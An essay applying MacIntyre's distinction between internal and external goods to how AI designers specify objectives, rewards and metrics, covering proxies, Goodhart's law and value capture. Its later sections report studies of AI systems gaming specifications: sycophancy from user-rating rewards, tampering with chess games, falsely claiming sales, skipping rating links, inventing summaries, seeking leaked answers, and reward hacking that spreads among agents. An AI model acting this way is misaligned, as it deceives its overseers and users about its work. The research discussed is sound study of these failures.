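# Goods Internal and External to Practices as a Design Distinction for AI

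## MacIntyre's distinction and the design question

In moral philosophy, a good internal to a practice is one that a person can get only by taking part in a particular kind of activity. The usual example is a chess player's strategic imagination. An external good, such as money or fame, happens to come with the activity but can also be gained in other ways. Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), a Scottish-American philosopher, drew the distinction in *After Virtue* (1981), which argued for a return to an Aristotelian understanding of morality. In his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the book, Angier (2023) judges that the idea of internal goods, with the danger institutions pose to them, is alone enough to secure the book's lasting importance. He concedes that English-language moral philosophy has mostly proceeded without it.

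The distinction matters for AI because developers have to state, often in numbers, what a system should achieve. Much of what they want it to achieve, such as good science or good teaching, belongs to the kind of activity MacIntyre had in mind.

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from the book's fourteenth chapter, MacIntyre came to these activities by asking whether writers with very different lists of virtues shared a single concept of a virtue. Homer counted physical strength as an excellence. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have counted as a vice, and Benjamin Franklin included cleanliness and silence. MacIntyre thought they did share a concept, and his account of it begins with the activities in which people show their virtues. He first defines a virtue, in what he admits is a partial definition, as an acquired quality that people need to achieve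 the goods internal to practices and that enables them to do so, which means he must also define a practice.

### What counts as a practice

MacIntyre defines a practice as a coherent, complex, and socially established form of cooperative human activity. It has its own standards of excellence, which partly define it, and people realize its internal goods in trying to meet those standards. The definition also requires that, as people try to meet the standards, they become more able to excel and better understand what the activity is for.

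MacIntyre counts chess, football, architecture and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe, throwing a football with skill, bricklaying or planting turnips. He also includes physics, chemistry, biology, the work of the historian, painting, music, politics in Aristotle's sense and the making of family life, and he describes friends who pursue goods together as sharing in a practice.

He does not argue for these verdicts one by one. His closest thing to a reason is that a practice is never just a set of technical skills, even when the skills serve a single purpose and people enjoy exercising them for their own sake. In a practice, the purpose itself changes. On one plausible reading of the contrast, a bricklayer may get better at laying bricks while the idea of a well-laid wall stays about the same, whereas architects have repeatedly revised their idea of a good building. The Internet Encyclopedia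 of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* describes him as vague about the borders, and he says that the precise range of practices is not of the first importance at that stage of his argument. This leaves room for dispute over newer activities, such as posting on a social network.

Newcomers have to accept the standards of a practice before they can judge by them. MacIntyre writes that someone who starts listening to music but will not admit to being a poor judge of it will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about chess, where a player who simply announces that he is a grandmaster has stepped outside the game instead of reaching the top of it. The standards are open to criticism and do change, but critics have to learn them first.

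### Internal and external goods

Nobody can specify an internal good without mentioning the practice it belongs to. When MacIntyre tries to say what a chess player gains, he falls back on "a certain highly particular kind of" analytical skill and blames the meagerness of the available vocabulary. Beyond that, one has to point to actual games, though he allows that another game of the same specific kind might offer the same goods. Recognizing an internal good also takes experience of the practice. MacIntyre considers people without it incompetent to judge, though for painting he also accepts anyone willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. When somebody achieves an internal good, everyone who takes part in the practice benefits. Turner transformed the painting of seascapes, W. G. Grace advanced the art of batting in cricket, and each enriched a whole community of painters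 or cricketers.

External goods differ on all these points. Anyone can define money without mentioning chess, and a person can get rich through chess or through banking. External goods belong to whoever obtains them, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. MacIntyre thinks this is necessarily true of power and fame, and true of money because of circumstances. Competition for external goods therefore produces losers. People also compete for internal goods, but they do so by trying to excel, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a well-played game of chess benefits the loser too. Someone who wants only the external good has no reason not to cheat, like the child in MacIntyre's best-known example, who plays chess for candy.

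MacIntyre insists that external goods are genuine goods, and that no one can despise them altogether without a certain hypocrisy. In later work he renamed internal and external goods "goods of excellence" and "goods of effectiveness."

Internal goods come in two kinds, which MacIntyre illustrates with the history of portrait painting in Western Europe. In medieval paintings of saints, the face was an icon, and the question of whether it resembled Saint Peter's actual face did not arise. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters turned to likeness, painting the heavy eyelids and the lines around the mouth of one particular woman. Rembrandt combined the two in naturalistic portraits that were also icons, of a kind nobody had been able to conceive before. In MacIntyre's account, painters between Giotto and Rembrandt learned to show the face at any age as the face its owner deserves,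 an idea from George Orwell, who wrote that at fifty everyone has the face he deserves.

One good in this history is the excellence of the product, which includes both the painter's performance and the portrait itself. The other is what MacIntyre calls the good of a certain kind of life. A painter finds it in living a large or small part of life as a painter and in trying to advance the art.

A human painter tends to achieve the two goods together, but they can separate when a machine does some of the work. *Missing the point?*, a May 2026 post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies the distinction to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may still acquire the credential, but they lose the intellectual formation and the development of judgment that the work was supposed to give them. The essay they hand in might even be good, in which case a score based only on the essay would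 not reflect that loss.

### Institutions, and goals that move

In MacIntyre's usage, chess, physics and medicine are practices, while chess clubs, laboratories, universities and hospitals are institutions. No practice lasts long without an institution to sustain it. To survive, an institution has to acquire money, organize itself by power and status, and distribute money, power and status as rewards. A practice is therefore always vulnerable to the acquisitiveness and competitiveness of the institution it depends on. MacIntyre thinks a practice is protected by the justice, courage and truthfulness of at least some of the people in it. He is not hostile to institutions as such, since he thinks building and sustaining them has all the characteristics of a practice. The university in *Missing the point?* is an ordinary mixed case, because it has to distribute both internal and external goods,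 and for many students it is mainly a route to employment.

A company that makes AI systems is also an institution in this sense. It may employ people who care about medicine or teaching for its own sake, but it also has investors and a payroll, so the numbers it watches most closely are probably tied to its finances.

Practices also have no goal that stays fixed for all time. MacIntyre gives painting and physics as examples, and says that the history of an activity changes its goals. Rembrandt was partly attempting something different from what the icon painters had attempted, and he would probably have scored poorly under a careful thirteenth-century rule for grading icons. This is a difficulty for anyone who has to write down today what a system should aim at next year. Its severity depends partly on how often the designers can revise what they wrote.

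### How designers tell a system what they want

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) also uses MacIntyre's idea of a practice, and separates an AI system's outputs, such as a prediction, from the goals in the world to which they contribute, such as deciding on mortgage applications. An objective is what designers say they are building or training a system to bring about, and it usually concerns the goal more than the output. It may be only a passage of prose, as in the Model Spec, a document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave.

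In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a numerical reward signal changes what a model does; prose alone does not. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for a chatbot. The company gives the language model a prompt, rates the several responses it writes according to the reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and the others less likely. The signals have different weights, and one may measure whether an answer is correct while another measures whether users like it.

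A program can sometimes compute the reward by checking an answer, as with a sum. For most conversation nobody knows how to write such a program, so designers use human judges, who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to predict which responses people will prefer, and its scores serve as the chatbot's reward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control theory as well as to recent machine learning.

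Lambert explains that the technique works as well as it does because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Lambert calls the comparisons a proxy signal and thinks nobody could capture complex human values directly in a single reward function, though others in the field may disagree.

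A product metric is a number a company uses to judge and adjust a product, such as its daily users or the share of responses that earn a thumbs-up. Companies sometimes use these metrics in training too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in its training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages such sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

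The company's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem and that user ratings probably amplified it, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of a single metric. It does show that an objective, a reward signal and a product metric can diverge within one product. The warning came from experienced model designers relying partly on judgment and taste, which is suggestive given MacIntyre's view that recognizing a practice's internal goods takes experience in that practice.

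### Proxies and targets

A protein scientist's salary is an external good, and her understanding of how a protein folds is an internal one. Her citation count, the number of times other papers refer to hers, is primarily a proxy for good research rather than either kind of good. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, groups it with test scores as a measure of education and step counts as a measure of health. Salary, understanding and citation count are easy to confuse because they often rise together in a well-run laboratory.

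A measure can stand in for a good even when no one is trying to score well on it. Ratti discusses a widely used algorithm, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, that estimated patients' health risks from what had been spent on their care. The patients weren't trying to change their scores, but the algorithm still wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because spending tracks illness only among people who can get care when they need it.

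If a university hires and promotes by citation count, a scientist has reason to want a high count for the job and reputation it brings. The count is then an external good as well as a proxy. It belongs to a named person, people compete over it, and they can raise it without understanding proteins. Neth describes a department that measures its research success by its number of publications and tries to maximize it. At first the research improves. Later the members flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and the number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse.

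*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) precisely defines what separates a proxy from a measure that is simply bad. Every action in every situation gets two scores. One is the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and the other is the candidate measure. The measure is a proxy if the two scores are positively correlated over the situations and actions produced by some ordinary pattern of behavior, called the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers, and the aim is to keep the total commuting time of all vehicles low. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for that aim because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic.

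The correlation covers only ordinary behavior. A system that optimizes average speed will behave quite unusually if that scores higher, and the two scores may be unrelated for such behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when the optimized system ends up with a lower true reward than ordinary behavior would have produced. They found this in their traffic simulation, in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

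Neth gives a small worked example, built on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Let the value of a state of the world be x + y, where x is the amount of happiness in it and y the amount of beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and scarce resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of roughly 6.64. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so people maximize happiness alone. Happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty drops to zero, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight improvement if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. So fully maximizing a proxy can still do some good, and whether it does depends on the starting point as well as on what the proxy leaves out.

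A measure *targets* a good, by contrast, if its score keeps rising and falling with that good even when someone optimizes the score. This condition is extremely strict if there is no limit on the optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a measure is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to a change of scale, which designers can rarely expect. It seems more useful to ask whether a measure keeps tracking the good under the amount of optimization a given system will actually apply.

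Designers can also reduce the pressure on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing a system for straying from ordinary behavior can let it improve the true reward by optimizing a proxy, and that the penalty can be lighter when the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward. A system trained this way still has only a proxy, but the penalty keeps its behavior within the range where the proxy works.

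The design question is whether an objective, reward signal or product metric can target the goods internal to a practice, or can only serve as a proxy for them. Whether the AI system itself values those goods is a separate question. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction between the ethics that designers build into a system and any ethics of its own.

The traffic example makes the design question look easier than it is, because total commuting time is already a number and anyone can check average speed against it. Nobody has a comparable figure for a chess player's strategic imagination. The answer may also differ between the two kinds of internal good. Other painters can inspect a finished portrait and argue about its excellence, so there is at least some basis for measuring the product. The good of living as a painter is much harder to judge from the canvas.

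## Why a measure might fail to capture an internal good

MacIntyre was writing about painters and chess players, but four of his claims about internal goods count against any attempt to measure such goods. A fifth objection comes from more recent work on how metrics affect the people who live with them, and all five objections have serious replies.

### Describing a good by examples

A designer who wants to reward strategic imagination in chess would probably start by trying to define it. This is unlikely to work if MacIntyre is right that people can describe such a good only by pointing to actual games. The designer could count sacrifices, or moves that surprise a strong opponent, but a player could make many of both without showing any imagination. A definition that avoids this problem, such as "plays as an imaginative player would," is circular.

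A reward model doesn't need a definition of imagination in chess. The designer could have strong players compare pairs of games for imagination and train the model on their answers. The model would learn the idea from examples, which is roughly how MacIntyre thinks newcomers to chess learn it. His point about definitions therefore counts more against written scoring rules than against learned scores.

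But someone still has to find the right examples. In *The Score*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2026) recalls meeting computer scientists, a few years before ChatGPT, who were trying to build an AI that could make good art. One team measured success by how closely the system's output resembled the Netflix shows that people had watched for the most hours. Nguyen objected that they were training it to make addictive shows. They replied that this was the dataset they had, and that they would optimize for good art if he showed them a better one. Their position is understandable, since a streaming service records viewing hours automatically, while building a dataset of good art requires people to watch attentively and argue about what they saw.

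Examples also don't fully determine what a model learns. If the imaginative games in the sample happen to contain the most sacrifices, a model that counts sacrifices will predict the players' answers almost as well as one that recognizes imagination. The difference shows up only in games unlike those in the sample, which a heavily optimized system is likely to produce.

### Who is competent to judge

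MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods, which is awkward for a company that learns from its users' ratings. People usually ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis because they can't assess one themselves.

Institutions also have a reason to prefer measures that outsiders can follow. Prospect's interview-based profile *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) quotes Nguyen as saying that public transparency metrics "are designed to be comprehensible to nonexperts." He thinks they can miss the subtle choices experts make, or lead experts to pursue the metric instead of using their judgment.

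The obvious reply is to have practitioners do the judging. A company can pay radiologists to compare radiology reports, for example. MacIntyre also accepts willing learners as judges of painting, so a company could train other raters too. The reward model only has to match the judgments of people who are competent in his sense, without being a competent judge itself.

This answers the objection about competence, but competent judges can still produce a poor measure. Two websites rank philosophy departments and journals by prestige, using annual surveys compiled by small groups of professionals who know philosophy. Yet Nguyen reports that the rankings nearly ruined the subject for him. He went to graduate school to work on large questions, such as whether beauty is real, and wanted the respect of a few philosophers he admired. The rankings made him care instead about the average respect of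 the whole profession, and he spent years writing small technical articles of the sort that highly ranked journals accept.

Here the compilers asked about status, which is an external good, and then averaged the answers, so the differences among the judges disappeared. A company that hires excellent radiologists also has to decide what to ask them and what to do when they disagree.

### Standards that change

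A measure records what its judges valued when it was made, so it gradually becomes less accurate as the goals of the practice change. It will probably be least accurate for work like Rembrandt's, which changes the practice, because the judges have not yet learned how to value it.

Nguyen describes a reader who dislikes a post on Twitter (now X), keeps thinking about it, and eventually changes her mind because of it. She is unlikely to go back and click Like. The Like count reflects reactions on first reading, so it omits the effect of posts that change readers' minds slowly.

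Designers can reply that they are free to revise their measures, and they often do. Nguyen's earlier paper *Value Capture* (2024) describes careful revision. A man wants to be healthy in a full sense that he finds hard to put into words, which includes feeling good in his body and moving without clumsiness. For everyday purposes, he adopts a simpler goal and counts his steps. After a few months, he asks whether he feels better and his body works better, then keeps the step count, adds other goals to it, or gives it up. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy.

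The procedure works because the man can check the step count against something else. A company that judged its measure of good teaching only by whether the number had gone up would have no way to correct the measure. Asking current practitioners is better, but MacIntyre allows that practices decline as well as progress. If painters' standards fell for a generation, and designers updated a measure every year from painters' opinions, the measure's standards would fall too. Revision can keep a measure up to date, but its accuracy depends on who revises it and what they compare it with.

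### The good of a certain kind of life

The objections so far concern the excellence of the product. MacIntyre's other internal good, the life lived as a painter, raises a further objection. A reward signal that scored pictures perfectly would give the same score to a portrait that a painter had struggled with for a year and to an identical image that a program had generated in seconds. Improving the scoring wouldn't help, because the pictures don't differ and the painter's year of work is not part of either.

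A designer can reply by measuring what happens to the people taking part. Researchers could test whether students who used an AI tutor can still write an essay without it, or find out how many amateur painters are still painting two years later. A measure also doesn't need to contain the good it tracks. Doctors learn something about a patient's health from a pulse reading, for example.

But measures of people can be just as crude as measures of products. In his first job as a professor, Nguyen had to collect data on student success for his department. Administrators had defined success as a weighted average of the graduation rate and the speed of graduation. Those numbers concern the students themselves, but they captured almost nothing he and his colleagues cared about in teaching. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) makes the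 same criticism of algorithms that predict student success. If they optimize for graduation rate, they miss any growth in curiosity, reflectiveness or creativity.

How people feel while pursuing a goal may be better evidence. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people try out goals and learn from how life goes under them. Interest and engagement suggest that a goal suits a person, while boredom and listlessness suggest that it doesn't. Researchers could ask people about these feelings, but they would need to ask about more than absorption, because a slot machine can also hold someone's attention for hours. This seems enough to answer the claim that nobody can measure the good of a certain kind of life at all. But the evidence comes from following people over months or years, and a system that learns only from scores for its outputs never receives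 it.

### Value capture

Even a fairly accurate measure may change what people want. Nguyen calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, they encounter an explicit version of those values in their surroundings, often an institution, and this version is typically simplified or numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life. The definition applies whether or not they agreed to this. Many people, for example, buy a step counter because they hope the count will govern how much they walk.

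His main example comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings existed, some schools concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law and others on serving poor communities nearby, and choosing among them led many applicants to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula depends mostly on entering students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school that kept to an unusual mission usually fell in the rankings, and its donations and applications then dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since given up their original missions.

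Nguyen distinguishes the administrators from the applicants. An administrator may have the same values as before but face bad incentives. Some applicants were also responding to incentives, since employers read the rankings too. But most of them, according to Espeland and Sauder, seemed to care about the rankings directly, and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. In a less obvious form of capture, a scholar still says she cares about truth and understanding, but checks the citation count whenever she wants to know whether an article was good.

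Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve this, because institutions need numbers that officials can compare without local knowledge. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter's account of how land measurement changed in England. People once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so a ruler who gave each soldier one hide would have treated them about equally. But only someone who knew the local soil and weather could say how much land made a hide. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record acres, add them up and compare them, although ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry.

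Grades, like acres, are a standardized measure. A teacher's written comments can discuss the originality of an essay and the clarity of its argument, and can give a nursing student different advice from a future lawyer, but an admissions officer can't sort ten thousand such comments in a spreadsheet. People who share no background can all use a grade average because it leaves out the details that take background to understand. Nguyen argues that an institution needs its numbers to be rigid and to mean the same thing everywhere, and that this makes them poor values for a person to adopt. The problem doesn't depend on greed or malice, and a charity would need such numbers too.

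Practitioners who write their own metric face part of the same problem. Nguyen took part in a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The group chose targets of 5 percent more faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color, because faculty representatives could track those figures for years, even as the representatives changed. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work in new appointments, but the group had no measure of creativity it could use on that scale.

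The best reply to all this comes from Nguyen's own life. Rock climbers grade routes by difficulty, and a climber's unofficial score is the hardest grade they can climb. Nguyen says he came to love the feeling of moving well, and that he could never have found it without the scoring system, which made him pay close attention to his body. MacIntyre's child, who starts playing chess for candy and may come to love the game, is similar. After some years the grades made Nguyen miserable, so he changed his goal and began to climb moderate routes as smoothly as he could. A score can therefore lead a person to an internal good, provided they can put the score aside later. Nguyen lost nothing by doing so, whereas a law school that ignored its rank lost money and students.

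Nguyen also thinks that a shared number is sometimes worth its drawbacks. In *Value Capture*, he says people gain a great deal by pursuing the same precise target for vaccination rates or carbon emissions, but he finds it much harder to see what they would gain by sharing one specification of musical value.

Another reply is that AI may reduce the need for portable numbers. In *Games & Metrics*, the notes to a podcast conversation with Nguyen, Garfield suggests that language models can translate between perspectives and ground general insights in personal detail. An admissions officer might then ask a model about all ten thousand sets of comments. This could help, but an officer with a hundred places to fill still has to rank the applicants, and the model might end up producing the grade.

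For AI designers, value capture weakens two of the earlier replies. Practitioners can judge outputs and revise measures only if they still have their own sense of what is good. If a company trains a reward model on the verdicts of scholars who already judge articles by citations, the model will learn to predict citations, however experienced the scholars are. Keeping a reward signal private would protect practitioners from chasing it, but it would do less for the company's own staff, who see their product metrics every day.

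### Goodhart's law

Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The general form of Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less trustworthy when people start selecting or acting based on it. One version of the law involves no change in anybody's behavior, although people often associate the law with cheating.

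Suppose that every essay in a large pile has some true quality, the good, and that a grader's score, the proxy, equals the good plus noise. The noise comes from things like the grader's mood. The good and the noise are independent. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and they have the same variance, which means that they are equally spread out. Now take an essay that scores 4. Its score is the sum of two quantities that had exactly the same distribution before anyone saw the total, so there is no reason to credit one of them with more of it than the other. The expected good is 2, and so is the expected noise. The general formula is:

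expected good = score × variance of the good ÷ (variance of the good + variance of the noise)

If the noise had three times the variance of the good, an essay scoring 4 would have an expected good of only 1.

The shortfall grows as selection becomes more severe. If the variances of the good and the noise are both 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 essays will score about 4.6 on average, and its expected good will be about 2.3. A judge who could see the good directly would choose an essay with a good of about 3.2 on average. The expected good still rises with the score, at half the rate, so choosing by the proxy remains far better than choosing at random. This result depends on the good and the noise being normally distributed. If the noise is occasionally enormous and the good never is, the highest scores will consist almost entirely of noise, and the winning essay may be little better than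 average.

Deliberate gaming is different because it makes the noise depend on the writers' efforts. A writer whose essay has a good of 0 learns which phrases the grader likes and adds enough of them to gain 4 points. The essay then scores 4, but its good is still 0. Once many writers do this, the formula no longer describes the pile of essays. Reinforcement learning can have the same result without any intention to deceive, by making high-scoring phrases more frequent.

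The two problems also call for different remedies. Averaging the scores of two independent graders halves the variance of the noise, which raises the expected good of an essay scoring 4 from 2 to about 2.7. Averaging does not correct for a phrase that both graders like. Value capture differs from both problems, since a captured writer may be honest and work for the score because it has become her idea of a good essay.

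The example assumes that the good is a number separate from the score, and that the two differ only by chance. MacIntyre would be unlikely to accept that for strategic imagination. Still, the example shows how much a measure can overstate a good even when the assumptions favor measurement.

### Objections to the distinction itself

These arguments matter less if MacIntyre's distinction is unsound. Some business ethicists reject an important part of it, the claim that pursuing external goods tends to corrupt practices. They point out that pursuing external goods can also create practices. Jake Burton Carpenter began making snowboards in the 1970s as a get-rich-quick scheme, and his company did much to turn snowboarding into a sport. The internal goods of snowboarding couldn't have attracted anyone before it existed, so money and status may best explain why people deliberately found new practices.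 The critics add that W. G. Grace, a cricketer MacIntyre praises, was notoriously competitive and made a lot of money from a game he officially played as an amateur.

MacIntyre can accept much of this, since he never held that great violinists have to be good people. In his view, vicious or mean-spirited players rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice flourishing, and they deny themselves the experience of its internal goods. The critics do seem right that a person's motive is separate from the quality of the work. The same is true of a company, so a commercial motive doesn't show that its metric is bad. Snowboards are a favorable case, though. Sales were probably a decent proxy for their quality because most buyers ride them and can tell a good one, but sales would be a worse proxy for the quality of medical advice.

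There is also a tension in what MacIntyre says about institutions. He insists that external goods are genuine goods, which puts him with Aristotle, who accepted wealth and status in moderation. But he comes close to Plato, who sometimes treated them as not really good at all, when he writes of "the corrupting power of institutions," as though every institution had it. The business ethicists Geoff Moore and Ron Beadle prefer the Aristotelian reading. They blame corruption on the choices of particular managers, and cite Traidcraft, a British fair-trade company, as an example of a virtuous corporation.

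On the Platonic reading, any metric a company adopts is suspect, whereas on the Aristotelian reading a company can track its revenue and still serve a practice, so long as revenue doesn't decide everything. The Aristotelian reading fits better with MacIntyre's comparison of institution-building to a practice. It is also more useful for design, because it implies that designers can use metrics well or badly.

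A more radical objection comes from welfarism, the view that nothing matters in itself except how well lives go for those who live them. A welfarist would say that strategic imagination and money are both valuable because they make chess players' lives better. Internal and external goods would then be two routes to well-being, and a designer could ignore the distinction and measure well-being directly.

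People who think a great portrait has some value even if nobody ever benefits from it will reject welfarism, and facts about AI are unlikely to settle this old disagreement. But a welfarist has practical reasons to keep the distinction. Nguyen's own case against value capture is close to welfarist. He argues in *Value Capture* that people should adjust their values to their circumstances because they flourish more when they do, and he leaves open whether control over one's values is also good in itself. Well-being is no easier to quantify than good teaching, and a survey of life satisfaction can go wrong in most of the ways described above. If a chess player's well-being depends partly on something she can get only from chess, a welfarist judging whether a new training program is good for her has to find out how it affects her chess.

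## Chess and the reward for winning

MacIntyre introduces internal goods with an imaginary seven-year-old who is highly intelligent, has no particular wish to learn chess, and badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for every win. The adult also promises to play so that winning is difficult but not impossible. The child accepts and plays to win.

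MacIntyre points out that as long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat and none to refrain, provided the cheating succeeds. He hopes that in time the game's own goods, such as analytical skill and competitive intensity, will give the child reasons to try to excel in whatever way chess demands, as well as to win on a particular day. If the child cheats after that, he or she will be defeating himself or herself rather than the adult.

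A child can hardly get the weekly candy without playing, since the adult is sitting at the board. But the child can earn the bonus for winning without playing well, by moving a bishop while the adult answers the phone. Anyone who rewards an AI system for a result has a similar problem and has to consider how else the system could produce that result.

### Language models that take shortcuts

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, found that language models told to beat a strong chess program sometimes tampered with the game instead, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts. This is specification gaming, or scoring highly on a stated measure by means its designers did not intend. The parallel with the child is imperfect, because a model in ordinary use receives no reward while it works and acts only on its instructions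 and whatever habits it acquired in training.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for such habits in eight settings. In one, the model is a sales agent on the last day of the quarter. The genuine sales in its email fall short of its quota, but it can make up the difference by recording a colleague's sale as its own. In another, the model handles customer service and should send every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. A data-entry setting includes an empty task file. The automatic check covers only the format of the answers, so a model can pass by inventing a summary of an article it never saw.

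All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models with public weights. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first to reason with reinforcement learning, on data that included mathematics and coding problems. The second model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the first models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to game anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar tricks or instilled a general style of reasoning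 that leads to them.

Other evidence also points to training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every coding model it tested tried to get hold of the answer to a hard problem instead of working it out, and interpreted this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and all of them cheated, but the more capable ones were no more likely to do so.

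Newer results vary widely between tests. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, plants bait that leads to a ready-made answer in each task. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain tasks involving games and in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios. Infobae also describes a Claude model that had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs, wrote that looking at the file would be wrong, and read it in its next action.

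By contrast, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of only 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved. But CheatBench does not expressly forbid using the bait, and a model's cheating rate probably depends heavily on how clearly a test forbids the shortcut.

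### How one cheat affects the others

MacIntyre holds that vicious players rely on the virtues of others, and this applies to cheats. A tournament can survive one cheat because the other players are honest and the results still mean something.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens to the others when the players are AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

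Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more, even with no cheat to copy, when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

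Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, and the cheat also demonstrates a method when every honest solution fails.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. In one experiment with a single cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings.

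These results partly support MacIntyre. An "accepted" label is useful to a team only if most accepted code works, so a cheat that earns the label benefits from other agents' honesty. The warnings also show how much can depend on a few truthful members. But MacIntyre describes cheats who rely on the honesty of others, whereas the cheats in these teams also made others less honest. A practice in which cheating spreads this easily could lose the honest majority that its cheats rely on.

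It's unclear how far this extends beyond the experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### AlphaZero's reward

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from a reward about as crude as the child's bonus. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it began with random moves and learned entirely from games against itself. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing added for sound openings, elegant plans or even captured pieces. After nine hours of training and 44 million games,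 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero had no way to cheat. Its neural network assigned a probability to every conceivable move, and the software set the probability of each illegal move to zero. The software also applied the rules to decide when a game was over and who had won. AlphaZero could not edit the board or change the result. Its opponent improved along with it, so the weak play that won early games would not have kept winning.

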